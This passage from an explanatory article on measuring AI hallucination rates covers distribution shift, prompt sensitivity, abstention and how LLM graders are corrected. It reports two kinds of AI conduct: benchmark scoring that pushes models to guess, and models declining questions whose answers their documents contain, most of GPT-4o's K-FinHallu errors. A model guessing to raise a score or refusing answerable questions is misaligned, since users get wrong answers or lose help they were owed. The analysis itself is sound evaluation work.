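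Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, yet references should have a low singleton rate, since researchers list their publications on web pages, CVs and indexes. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but rarity doesn't explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

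The comparison between generating and judging answers also covers errors caused by a model's limited design. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them identically, and it will be wrong at least half the time if they are equally common. More data wouldn't help, but a model that could use the whole sentence could easily tell them apart.

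The bounds apply less to finished assistants than to pretrained models, because developers don't have to keep an assistant calibrated in this sense. Later training can teach it to abstain where a pretrained model would guess, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated for this reason. An assistant can also search documents for facts. Das and Srivastava treat these documents as an addition to its training data, which leaves fewer statements unseen, though the assistant may still make claims that the documents don't support.

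Kalai and colleagues attribute assistants' continued hallucination to a different cause, the way benchmarks are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer or requirement as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can only raise the score on such a test, so developers who select models by their scores end up favoring those that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

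An experiment in the journal version shows how the usual scoring can discourage an improvement. Kalai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, and made it abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%. Right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank GPT-5 higher without the abstention rule.

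## When users' queries differ from the training data

A hallucination probability applies to one query distribution. The guarantee of Suzuki and colleagues covers only queries from μ, the distribution that supplied the training questions. A company that tests its chatbot on last year's questions learns its error rate for last year's users. If this year's users ask different things, the model still fails on the same inputs, but those inputs may come up more or less often.

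### Two bounds on the new error rate

Let ν be the new query distribution, and suppose for now that the acceptable answers stay the same. The total variation distance, TV(μ, ν), is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any set of queries. The failure set is one such set, so

new error ≤ old error + TV(μ, ν).

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a version for yes-or-no questions with twice this distance. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the tighter form above.

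The other bound uses ratios. If no query is more than w times as likely under ν as under μ, then the failure set as a whole can't be more than w times as likely either:

new error ≤ w × old error.

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, prove this by adding up the errors query by query.

The museum's chatbot from the first section reaches both limits. When the roof leaked, the probability of the question about the roof rose from 0.001 to 0.6, and that of the question about opening hours fell from 0.6 to 0.001. The distance between the two distributions is 0.599, and the largest ratio of new to old probability is 600. Model A fails only on the roof question, so its error probability rose from 0.001 to 0.6, which equals both 0.001 + 0.599 and 600 × 0.001.

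The same shift lowered Model B's error rate from 0.6 to 0.001, because B fails only on questions about opening hours. The size of a shift therefore limits how much the error rate can change but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

The distance bound is more useful when a few queries are entirely new. If 1% of this year's queries are about an event that nobody asked about before, and the rest are distributed as they were, w is infinite but the error rate rises by at most one percentage point. The ratio bound is more useful when the old error is tiny. If the old error is one in a million and w is 50, the new error is at most 0.005%, even if the distributions are far apart. The two bounds can also be combined. If all but a share t of the new queries are at most w times as likely as before, the new error is at most w × old error + t.

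### A low average with a high error rate for some users

Suppose that common queries make up 99% of a chatbot's traffic and it answers 0.1% of them wrongly. Rare queries make up the other 1%, and it answers 40% of those wrongly. Its average error rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 0.5%.

A user whose queries are half common and half rare gets a wrong answer about 20% of the time, which is 40 times the average rate. The table is based on the assumption that users differ only in their mix of common and rare queries.

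| Share of rare queries | Actual error rate | Limit from the distance | Limit from the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 49.5% | 25% |
| All | 40% | 99.5% | 50% |

If a group of users sends a share g of all queries, no query can be more than 1/g times as likely within the group as it is overall, so the ratio bound limits the group's error rate to at most the average divided by g. With an average error rate of 0.5%, that limit is 100% or higher for any group that sends 0.5% of queries or less, so it guarantees nothing for such a group.

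Because w is 50, a developer using the ratio bound to guarantee the half-and-half user an error rate of 1% would have to reduce the average to 0.02%. How much more data this takes depends on the ground truth. Pagnoni and colleagues show that if a type of problem is efficiently learnable without a shift, it remains learnable with one, and the number of examples grows only as a power of w. In the earlier example of a rule that fits in 1,000 bits, about 50 times as many examples are enough to divide the permitted error by 50, provided that all the examples are correct. (The formula given there grows faster, with 1/ε², because it also covers cases where no rule fits the data perfectly.) But a model that has to memorize unrelated answers can need far more data. Under the slow power-law distribution used earlier, dividing the remaining error by 50 takes about 10¹⁷ times as many correct answers.

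It is also hard to measure how far apart two query distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately estimate the distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. They propose a narrower distance that considers only the sets of inputs on which two models from a limited class could disagree. One can approximate this distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does little better than chance, the distributions are close by this measure.

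The narrower distance doesn't help if the class includes every lookup table. Two tables can disagree on any finite set of queries, which makes this distance as large as the total variation distance. As with the no-free-lunch bounds, improving on the worst case requires some assumption about language or the model.

### Where the differences come from

Correct answers can change even when the distribution of queries stays the same. If the museum changes its opening hours, 60% of visitors still ask the same question, and a model that learned the old hours now gives all of them the wrong answer. The distance between the query distributions is zero, so neither bound above applies. Ben-David and colleagues add a third term for such changes, which here is the share of queries whose correct answer has changed. Suzuki and colleagues treat the ground truth as fixed.

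The link between rare training facts and hallucination can also change when the test data comes from a different period. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tested this on chemical compositions. When the evaluation data had the same distribution as the training data, a higher singleton rate led to more output that was absent from the training data, including more hallucination. On test data from a different period, a higher singleton rate instead moved probability from hallucinations to discoveries. That test data was nearly 13 times as far from the training data as an unshifted comparison set, measured by how often each chemical element appears. Predicting the error rate on future facts from a singleton rate therefore requires some assumption about how those facts will differ from past ones.

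Queries also differ from the training data because people write about what they know and ask about what they don't. Training data may mention the capital of France thousands of times, but few adults need to ask what it is. Queries may therefore concern obscure facts more often than documents do, and the missing mass is high for those facts.

Specialists are like the user in the example whose queries are half rare. A pharmacist may spend all day asking about interactions between obscure drugs. Speakers of less-used languages can be even further from the average. If one language accounts for 0.01% of traffic, a chatbot could answer every query in it wrongly and add only 0.01 percentage points to its average error rate. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 250,000 wrong answers a day. The ratio bound would guarantee these speakers an error rate of at most 1% only if the average error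 rate were at most one in a million.

Someone who wants a model to fail can keep trying queries until it answers one wrongly. If the model is wrong on one ordinary query in 200, this takes 200 attempts on average. If it is wrong on one in a million, this takes a million, but a program can make the attempts if it can recognize a wrong answer. The attacker can then send the successful query repeatedly, so the error rate for that traffic is 100%. In this case, whether a failure exists matters more than how often ordinary users encounter it. But the failures that the diagonal argument guarantees may be out of an attacker's reach, because for some orderings of the models they begin only at inputs about as long as the model's own file.

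AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also write queries, such as instructions to other models. Replacing the model inside an agent changes the queries as well as the answers, so the old and new models can't be compared on a fixed query distribution μ. A mistake at one step can become part of the next query.

### Human users and simulated users

Developers often test chatbots with simulated users, language models that play the customer. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared simulated users with real people on four tasks: planning a trip, planning a meal, choosing a gift and learning a skill. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users with 85 profiles.

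The two groups wrote very differently:

| | Human users | Simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with a polite tone | 5% | 99.8% |
| Conversations in which the user promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Average length of the assistant's reply, in tokens | 1,308 | 496 |

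Annotators flagged significantly more hallucinations in the conversations with human users, whether counted by conversation or by reply. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people's more detailed requests, such as for a specific weather forecast or the web address of a course, which can require information the assistant doesn't have.

The comparison has several confounds. The human participants flagged hallucinations in their own conversations, while third parties checked the simulated ones, so the two groups of annotators may have had different standards or noticed different mistakes. People also talked to models from the GPT series, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek V3, while simulated users talked only to GPT models. Wang and colleagues say that their contrasts between the two kinds of user held up when they separated GPT from other assistants, but their examples concern feedback and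 the specificity of questions, not hallucination.

The amount of text may also explain part of the gap. The assistants wrote about three times as much per conversation for people as for simulated users, estimated by multiplying the number of exchanges by reply length. More text usually contains more claims, so more conversations would include an error even if each claim were equally reliable.

The study is therefore good evidence that simulated users send different queries than people do, but weaker evidence that those differences cause the gap in hallucinations. A developer who tests only with simulated users could underestimate the error rate that people will see. The study also suggests that queries written by other models aren't necessarily harder than queries from people.

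### The same question with different text around it

In the formal theory, two phrasings of a question are different strings, so rewording questions changes the query distribution. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often different opening text makes a model get a question wrong that it otherwise gets right. They tested three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two sets of factual questions.

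Simhi and colleagues first generated six answers to each question, using a prompt that began with three sample questions and their answers. All six were correct for about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions. They then asked the questions with six correct answers again, using one sample question and new opening text. The table gives the range across the three models.

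| Opening text | Newly wrong, TriviaQA | Newly wrong, Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic requests and instructions | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instructions to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A persona, such as a hesitant user | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story with typos about a weak student who only needs to pass | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Llama changed its answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. The story about the weak student, which combines typing errors with permission to do badly, produced more errors than the realistic text for every model on both datasets. These prompts put only mild pressure on the models and were not found by searching for queries that fail.

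These percentages cover only questions that the model answered reliably at first, so they aren't overall error rates. For Llama on TriviaQA, 5.2% of the reliably answered questions is about 3.4% of all questions. The percentages also leave out questions that went from wrong to right, so the net effect of the new text is unknown. Some of the change may come from using one sample question instead of three.

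Different opening texts caused errors on largely different questions. Of the questions that produced errors under at least one of two types of text, only 29–47% did so under both. A benchmark with one standard prompt will therefore miss many errors that appear under another prompt, even if the average score hardly changes between them.

Abstaining when the model is unsure would prevent only some of these errors. In further tests with realistic prompts, Simhi and colleagues found that models made 9% to 43% of such errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The models tested are small and date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

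### Abstaining on unfamiliar queries

A model can avoid errors under any query distribution if it is allowed to abstain often enough. For example, a Rote Memorizer that replies "I don't know" to every question outside its table is never wrong, but it is useless to someone who asks only new questions.

*Beyond Perturbations* (2020) describes a less extreme method for yes-or-no questions. The learner receives n old queries with answers and n new queries without them. It returns a rule for answering and a set of queries on which to use the rule. According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), the share of new queries that it answers wrongly is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the possible rules are. If d is 100 and n is a million, the bound is about 1%.

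The method also abstains on only a small share of future queries from the old distribution, but it may abstain on any number of the new ones. This freedom to abstain allows an error guarantee with no limit on the shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes abstention as the mechanism that gets around the hardness of learning under arbitrary shifts.

The learner must see some of the new queries in advance, and the 2020 paper proves that this requirement is unavoidable. The guarantee also requires d to be finite, but d is infinite for the class of all lookup tables. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the ground truth that Suzuki and colleagues deliberately avoid.

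A developer may instead want a warning when a shift is harmful. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on examples with known answers. If the model can do both easily, the batch is probably unfamiliar. On 14 datasets, the monitor detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones.

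With fixed settings, its false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen threshold and K is the number of calibration runs. For a threshold of 5% and 99 runs, this limit is 6%. There is no equally strong guarantee that it will detect a harmful shift. The detection theorem covers only severe shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the theorem's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks for which they estimated it.

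### The open-world argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu gives a separate argument for inevitability, based on distribution shift. His open world assumption is that an intelligent system has to deal with unbounded space, time and tasks, so it can't rely on the future being like the past. He cites Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that gets food at the same time every day, concludes that it always will, and is then slaughtered.

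In such a world, he argues, training can remove the false memorization described earlier but not false generalization, where a model picks the wrong one of several rules that fit its data. He rejects abstaining on everything new, because a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2. He argues that a second model that filters out errors wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would also have to generalize.

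This argument doesn't require infinitely many inputs. But Bowen Xu's objection to the theorems of Xu and colleagues, that real inputs have limited length, also applies to his own conclusion. If the inputs are finite and the answers fixed, a complete table of answers would leave nothing to generalize about. If the answers change, he classifies the resulting errors as outdated knowledge, not hallucination. False generalization is therefore unavoidable because nobody can collect all the answers in advance, which is a limit on data, though a severe one in practice.

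All of this is consistent with Suzuki and colleagues' theorem, which covers only a fixed query distribution and a fixed ground truth. Bowen Xu agrees that errors can become rare when the training and test distributions match.

His argument does weaken their practical conclusion that troublesome hallucinations come from the dataset or the algorithm. No dataset collected before an election can record who won. One could still blame the algorithm if the model names a winner instead of abstaining, but neither a better algorithm nor a better pre-election dataset would let the model reliably answer who won.

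Here too, "inevitable" means that errors are possible, not that they are frequent. Past data can't guarantee that a generalization is correct, but a generalization without a guarantee may still be right nearly every time. A turkey that expects food on each of 200 mornings and is killed on the last has an error rate of 0.5%. The severity of that one error doesn't change how often errors happen.

Bowen Xu also cites a no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible set of answers were equally likely, a model could only guess at new questions, so errors would be common. But he doesn't think the real world is like that, and says no system could adapt to a wholly unstable environment. *Innovation* derives a rate for output that goes beyond the training data, but only by assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts.

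If we know how fast an open world changes, we can limit how much a model's error rate will rise. Suppose that each month the query distribution moves by at most 0.3% in total variation distance, and the correct answers to at most 0.2% of queries change. The error rate of a model that nobody updates can then rise by at most 0.5 percentage points a month, or 6 points in a year. This limit will be much lower for questions about arithmetic than for questions about the news. Pagnoni and colleagues mention earlier work by Bartlett that proves learning guarantees from a similar limit on drift.

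## How an error rate on real queries is estimated

Both bounds in the previous section assume that the error rate on the old queries is known. Nobody can calculate that rate exactly, because it depends on the probability of every query and on whether the model's answer to each one is acceptable. Developers estimate it by sampling queries, grading the model's answers and counting the failures. Each step can bias the estimate, sometimes by more than the true error rate.

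### Drawing the queries

The simplest method is to pick messages uniformly at random from the logs. The sample then follows the query distribution μ, but somebody who sends 200 messages a day counts 200 times as much as somebody who sends one. To estimate the error rate the average user experiences, a developer would pick users at random and then one message at random from each.

Researchers often have to filter the logs first. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a test set called AuthenHallu from a million conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and removed any with redacted text, such as personal names, or with very short or very long queries. After they also removed duplicates and unsafe content, about 48,000 remained. They grouped these by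 topic, dropped topics such as writing stories and code because such output is hard to grade objectively, and took the 400 conversations closest to the centers of the remaining groups.

These filters made the annotation manageable but changed which queries the error rate describes. Excluding redacted names probably removed many questions about private individuals, whose details are often rare in training data. Choosing conversations near the center of each group excluded unusual queries, on which models may fail more often. Weighting can correct for an underrepresented kind of query only if the sample includes some queries of that kind.

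Privacy also limits what developers can use. To test GPT-5.5 before its release, OpenAI took conversations from recent traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own last reply and labeled the results automatically. It was looking for disallowed content, but the same method could measure hallucinations. The earlier replies still come from the old model, though, and users might have responded differently to the new one.

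OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, compares such a simulation with real traffic for a model already in use. The simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.5 across the kinds of misbehavior OpenAI tracked. With that gap, a simulated rate of 1% could mean a real rate of 0.7% or 1.5%.

### Claims, answers and conversations

The hallucination probability is a rate per answer, but developers also calculate rates per claim or per conversation. In AuthenHallu, 251 of the 800 answers (31%) contained a hallucination, as did 163 of the 400 conversations (41%). The rate per claim is usually lower than the rate per answer, as in the earlier example of a 50-claim answer.

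The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing four models, GPT-4o has a slightly higher share of incorrect claims than o3 (12.9% against 12.7%), but o3 has a higher share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). These measures differ in severity as well as in unit, since the share of incorrect claims includes minor errors.

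If a model may decline to answer, its error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes all questions or only those it answered. Suppose a model gets 450 of 1,000 questions right and 50 wrong, and declines the other 500. If an update lets it answer 400 of the declined questions correctly and changes nothing else, the error rate stays at 5% of all questions but falls from 10% to about 5.6% of answered questions.

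| Wrong answers as a share of | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all questions | 50 of 1,000 = 5% | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| questions answered | 50 of 500 = 10% | 50 of 900 = 5.6% |
| questions not answered correctly | 50 of 550 = 9.1% | 50 of 150 = 33% |

The update only improved the model, yet the rate in the last row more than tripled. That rate measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly, so it is a poor measure of how often users see errors. The share of all questions answered wrongly is closest to the hallucination probability when declining is acceptable.

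The choice of denominator can change which model has the higher error rate in real comparisons too. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the larger model, gpt-5-thinking, got 40% of all SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 26% for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. Of the questions each model attempted, the larger model got about 42% wrong and the smaller one about 54%.

### Deciding which answers are wrong

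Even short answers require a rule for grading hedges. OpenAI grades SimpleQA answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the only correct answer is one footballer, a reply that names him and adds that another player may also have scored counts as incorrect, even though the second name is hedged.

Longer answers give annotators more to disagree about. Three trained annotators independently graded the first 200 conversations in AuthenHallu. Their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lead annotator settled the disagreements, and a single annotator graded the other 200 conversations.

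People are too slow to grade very large samples, so developers use language models as graders. OpenAI used one with web access to check GPT-5's answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims it had extracted from the answers. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the reviewers did.

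An agreement rate isn't enough to judge a grader of rare errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a grader that passes every answer will agree with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time, even though it catches no errors. Judging the grader requires two numbers: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good answers that it flags.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5's ability to detect wrong answers in Korean conversations about finance, in which an assistant has to answer from supplied documents. GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the wrong answers and flagged about 11% of the good ones. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, so about 88% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of answers were wrong and both rates stayed the same, about 7% of its flags would be correct.

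### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and a grader flags 90% of the wrong answers but also 3% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 297 of the 9,900 correct ones. The observed error rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers are correct.

If r is the true error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

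observed rate = c·r + f·(1 − r).

Solving for r gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to failure rates:

r = (observed rate − f) / (c − f).

In the example, this is (3.87% − 3%) / 87%, or 1%.

The correction requires c to be greater than f, meaning the grader flags wrong answers more often than good ones. If c equals f, the flags carry no information about r, and the formula divides by zero. The observed rate must also be at least f, or the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero.

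Developers have to estimate c and f from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the calibration set can have a different error rate from real traffic, even a much higher one, as long as c and f are the same in both.

However, the share of flags that are correct doesn't carry over in the same way. In the example, it would be 97% on a calibration set with equal numbers of good and wrong answers, but only 23% in traffic. A developer who multiplied the observed 3.9% by 97% would hardly correct it.

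The assumption that c and f stay the same can fail. In K-FinHallu, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both rewrote good answers so that they no longer addressed the question. GPT-5 caught 82% of GPT-4o's rewrites but only 41% of Gemini's, which often used related information from the same document. A catch rate measured on one model's errors may therefore be wrong for another's.

This is a particular problem when a developer compares two models. Suppose both are wrong on 1% of queries, but the grader flags 3% of the first model's good answers and 4% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer ones. If the developer corrects both models' rates using the 3% figure, the results will be 1% and 2.1%, so the second model will seem to make about twice as many errors.

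Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where using one model's calibration data for both models favored the less accurate one with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting c − f for each model, because a small value amplifies any mistake in the calibration, and a difference between the models is a reason not to share calibration data.

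Uncertainty about c and f also makes the corrected rate uncertain. With n graded answers, and a calibration set of g good and b wrong ones, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − r)²·f(1 − f)/g + r²·c(1 − c)/b] / (c − f)²,

where o is the observed rate. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds the condition that the graded sample and the calibration set are independent.) When errors are rare, the term with f dominates. With 1,000 good and 1,000 wrong answers in the calibration set, the 95% margin around the corrected 1% is about 1.2 percentage points, even if the grader processes an unlimited number of answers. The true rate could be practically zero or more than 2%.

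To narrow the margin to 0.1 points, people would have to check about 145,000 good answers for the calibration set. If they graded a random sample of traffic directly, about 38,000 answers would be enough. This fits a general finding by Lee and colleagues that a model grader saves the most human effort when about half of the answers are wrong. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven model graders gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly.

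### What a sample can establish

Suppose that people grade n independent answers perfectly and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. A higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. So with 95% confidence, the rate is below about 3/n.

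| Graded answers, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single error among three million answers raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 in a million. Bringing it back to one in a million takes about 4.7 million answers in total, with no further errors.

A popular chatbot produces three million answers in minutes, but one person grading them at five minutes each would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. A model grader with a false-alarm rate of 3% would flag about 90,000 answers even if all of them were good, and people would have to check each one. If the grader catches only 90% of errors, the sample also has to grow to about 3.3 million answers to make up for those it misses.

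The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent, but queries in the same conversation tend to fail together. In AuthenHallu, 163 conversations contain 251 wrong answers, so 88 of those conversations have two. If failures were independent, about 39 would. The 800 answers therefore estimate the error rate only as precisely as about 510 independent answers would, which widens the 95% margin of error from about 3.2 to 4 percentage points.

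The effect can be much larger in long conversations. Suppose the three million answers come from 300,000 conversations of ten answers each, and that if one answer in a conversation is wrong, all ten are. The sample then has only 300,000 independent observations, and the upper limit on the error rate is one in 100,000.

One remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the margin. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with the 82 papers in its data. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The spread of the results reflects differences between papers as well as within them. But resampling doesn't help if the sample contains no errors, because every new draw will also contain none. In that case, a cautious developer can use the 3/n rule with n as the number of conversations instead of the number of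 answers.

A published rate is hard to interpret without the sample size. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2%, and returned to 4.2% within about a day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the model's system card doesn't give the number of test items. The change would amount to about four answers on a 200-item test, which could easily be chance, but about 220 answers on a 10,000-item test.

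### Why test questions differ from traffic

If a model fails on 1% of queries, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten failures, too few to show which kinds of error are becoming less common. Many test designers therefore look for queries that are more likely than ordinary ones to produce errors.

OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says error rates on this set are expected to be much higher than in real use. The set also omits errors that users didn't notice, which may be the ones most likely to mislead them.

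Selecting queries by past failures can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5% of queries, independently. On the queries that the old model failed, its recorded error rate is 100% and the new model's is 5%, although the two are equally reliable. Rerunning the old model reduces this bias if its failures were partly due to chance, but the selected set still leaves out the queries that only the new model gets wrong.

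Other test sets contain deliberately inserted errors. Half of the 808 test items in K-FinHallu are conversations into which Cho and colleagues inserted one error, so the 50% error rate is a design choice. To see what models do without inserted errors, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer the other 404 items. A third model classified 282 of the 808 answers (35%) as hallucinations. Cho and colleagues also examined errors from a real financial chatbot.

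| Type of error | Inserted (404 errors) | Made by the two models (282 errors) | Real chatbot (224 errors) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts the documents or conversation | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| Adds unsupported claims | 19% | 5% | 37% |
| Doesn't address the question | 19% | 1% | 9% |
| Declines although the documents contain the answer | 13% | 67% | 5% |
| Answers although the documents don't contain the answer | 10% | 21% | 29% |

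The 35% rate depends heavily on counting unnecessary refusals as hallucinations. Excluding them lowers the rate to 11.5% and reverses the ranking of the two models. GPT-4o's errors fall from 214 to 28, while Gemini's fall from 68 to 65. Only 35 of the 808 answers (4.3%) contradicted the sources, added unsupported claims or missed the point of the question.

Cho and colleagues inserted errors because natural ones were too unevenly spread across types to test how well graders detect each type. For example, the two models produced only three answers that didn't address the question. They describe the result as a controlled stress test, not a reproduction of what happens in any particular service.

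The figures for the real chatbot come from a field test in which people assessed 2,265 answers. The assessors flagged 960 for various problems, including outdated source documents. Closer inspection of 434 of the flagged answers confirmed 224 hallucinations, or 51.6%. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of all answers.

This estimate assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of the flagged ones. If none of the other 526 flagged answers contained a hallucination, the rate would be 9.9%, and if all of them did, it would be 33.1%. Any hallucinations among the 1,305 answers that the assessors didn't flag would raise either figure.

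## Error rates measured on real and realistic queries

The Korean field test covered a single financial chatbot. For general-purpose chatbots, the measurement closest to real use comes from AuthenHallu, which Ren and colleagues describe as the first hallucination-detection test set built entirely from real conversations. Those conversations are from 2023, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

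### Conversations with the chatbots of 2023

Ren and colleagues found error rates of 31.4% in 800 answers and 40.8% in 400 conversations. These rates come from chats with 25 models between April and August 2023. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, took part in almost 46% of the conversations, and two others of the same size, Koala-13B and Alpaca-13B, took part in another 17%. Only 28 conversations involved the commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and only five involved GPT-4.

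The 31.4% includes more than false statements of fact. Of the 251 hallucinated answers, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 didn't fit the user's request and 9 contradicted themselves or the conversation. Counting only the first group lowers the rate to 19.6%. In one answer from the second group, the user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what the drug is. Ren and colleagues count this as a hallucination, though many developers would prefer it to an answer that correctly explained how to make the drug.

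The rate varied greatly by topic. It was 60% for mathematics and for dates and calendars, 36% for medical questions, 28% for finance and 17% for business writing. Six topics, including jokes and greetings, had no hallucinations. The 24 topics average only about 33 answers each, and a rate of 60% on 33 independent answers has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The difference between medicine and finance could therefore be due to chance, though the difference between mathematics and jokes is too large for that.

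The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people asked about. Several of the topics concern AI, such as chatbots, machine learning and prompt design, which suggests that many of these users were enthusiasts trying out the models. One user asked about a bat and a ball that cost $1.20 together, a variant of a well-known trick question, and the model muddled the algebra.

The measured rate can depend heavily on the grader. Ren and colleagues had six newer models look for the hallucinations that people had found in the same 800 answers. The share of hallucinations each model caught and the share of its flags that were right imply the rate it would have reported. That rate is about 14% for Mistral-7B and about 42% for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen-3-32B missed more than a third of the hallucinations, and more than a third of its flags were wrong, but these errors happened to cancel out, giving a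 rate of 32%, almost exactly the human figure.

### Prompts from ChatGPT's traffic

For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested four much better models, with web browsing, on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 22.0% for o3. The rate was 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 20.6% for GPT-4o.

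The share of individual claims that were wrong fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, and from 12.9% for GPT-4o to 9.6% for gpt-5-main. o3 made 7.7 correct claims per answer, and gpt-5-thinking made 7.2. Combined with the error rates, these figures imply that wrong claims per answer fell by about 70%, from about 1.12 for o3 to 0.34 for gpt-5-thinking. Making fewer claims explains little of this drop, since the number of correct claims fell by only 6%.

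For gpt-5-thinking, that is about one wrong claim for every three answers, but only one answer in 21 had a major error. Most of its wrong claims must have been minor or have appeared together in the same answers.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes results from a later test. According to the news site Aigazine, this test used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The share of answers with a major error was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of claims that were wrong was 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%, respectively.

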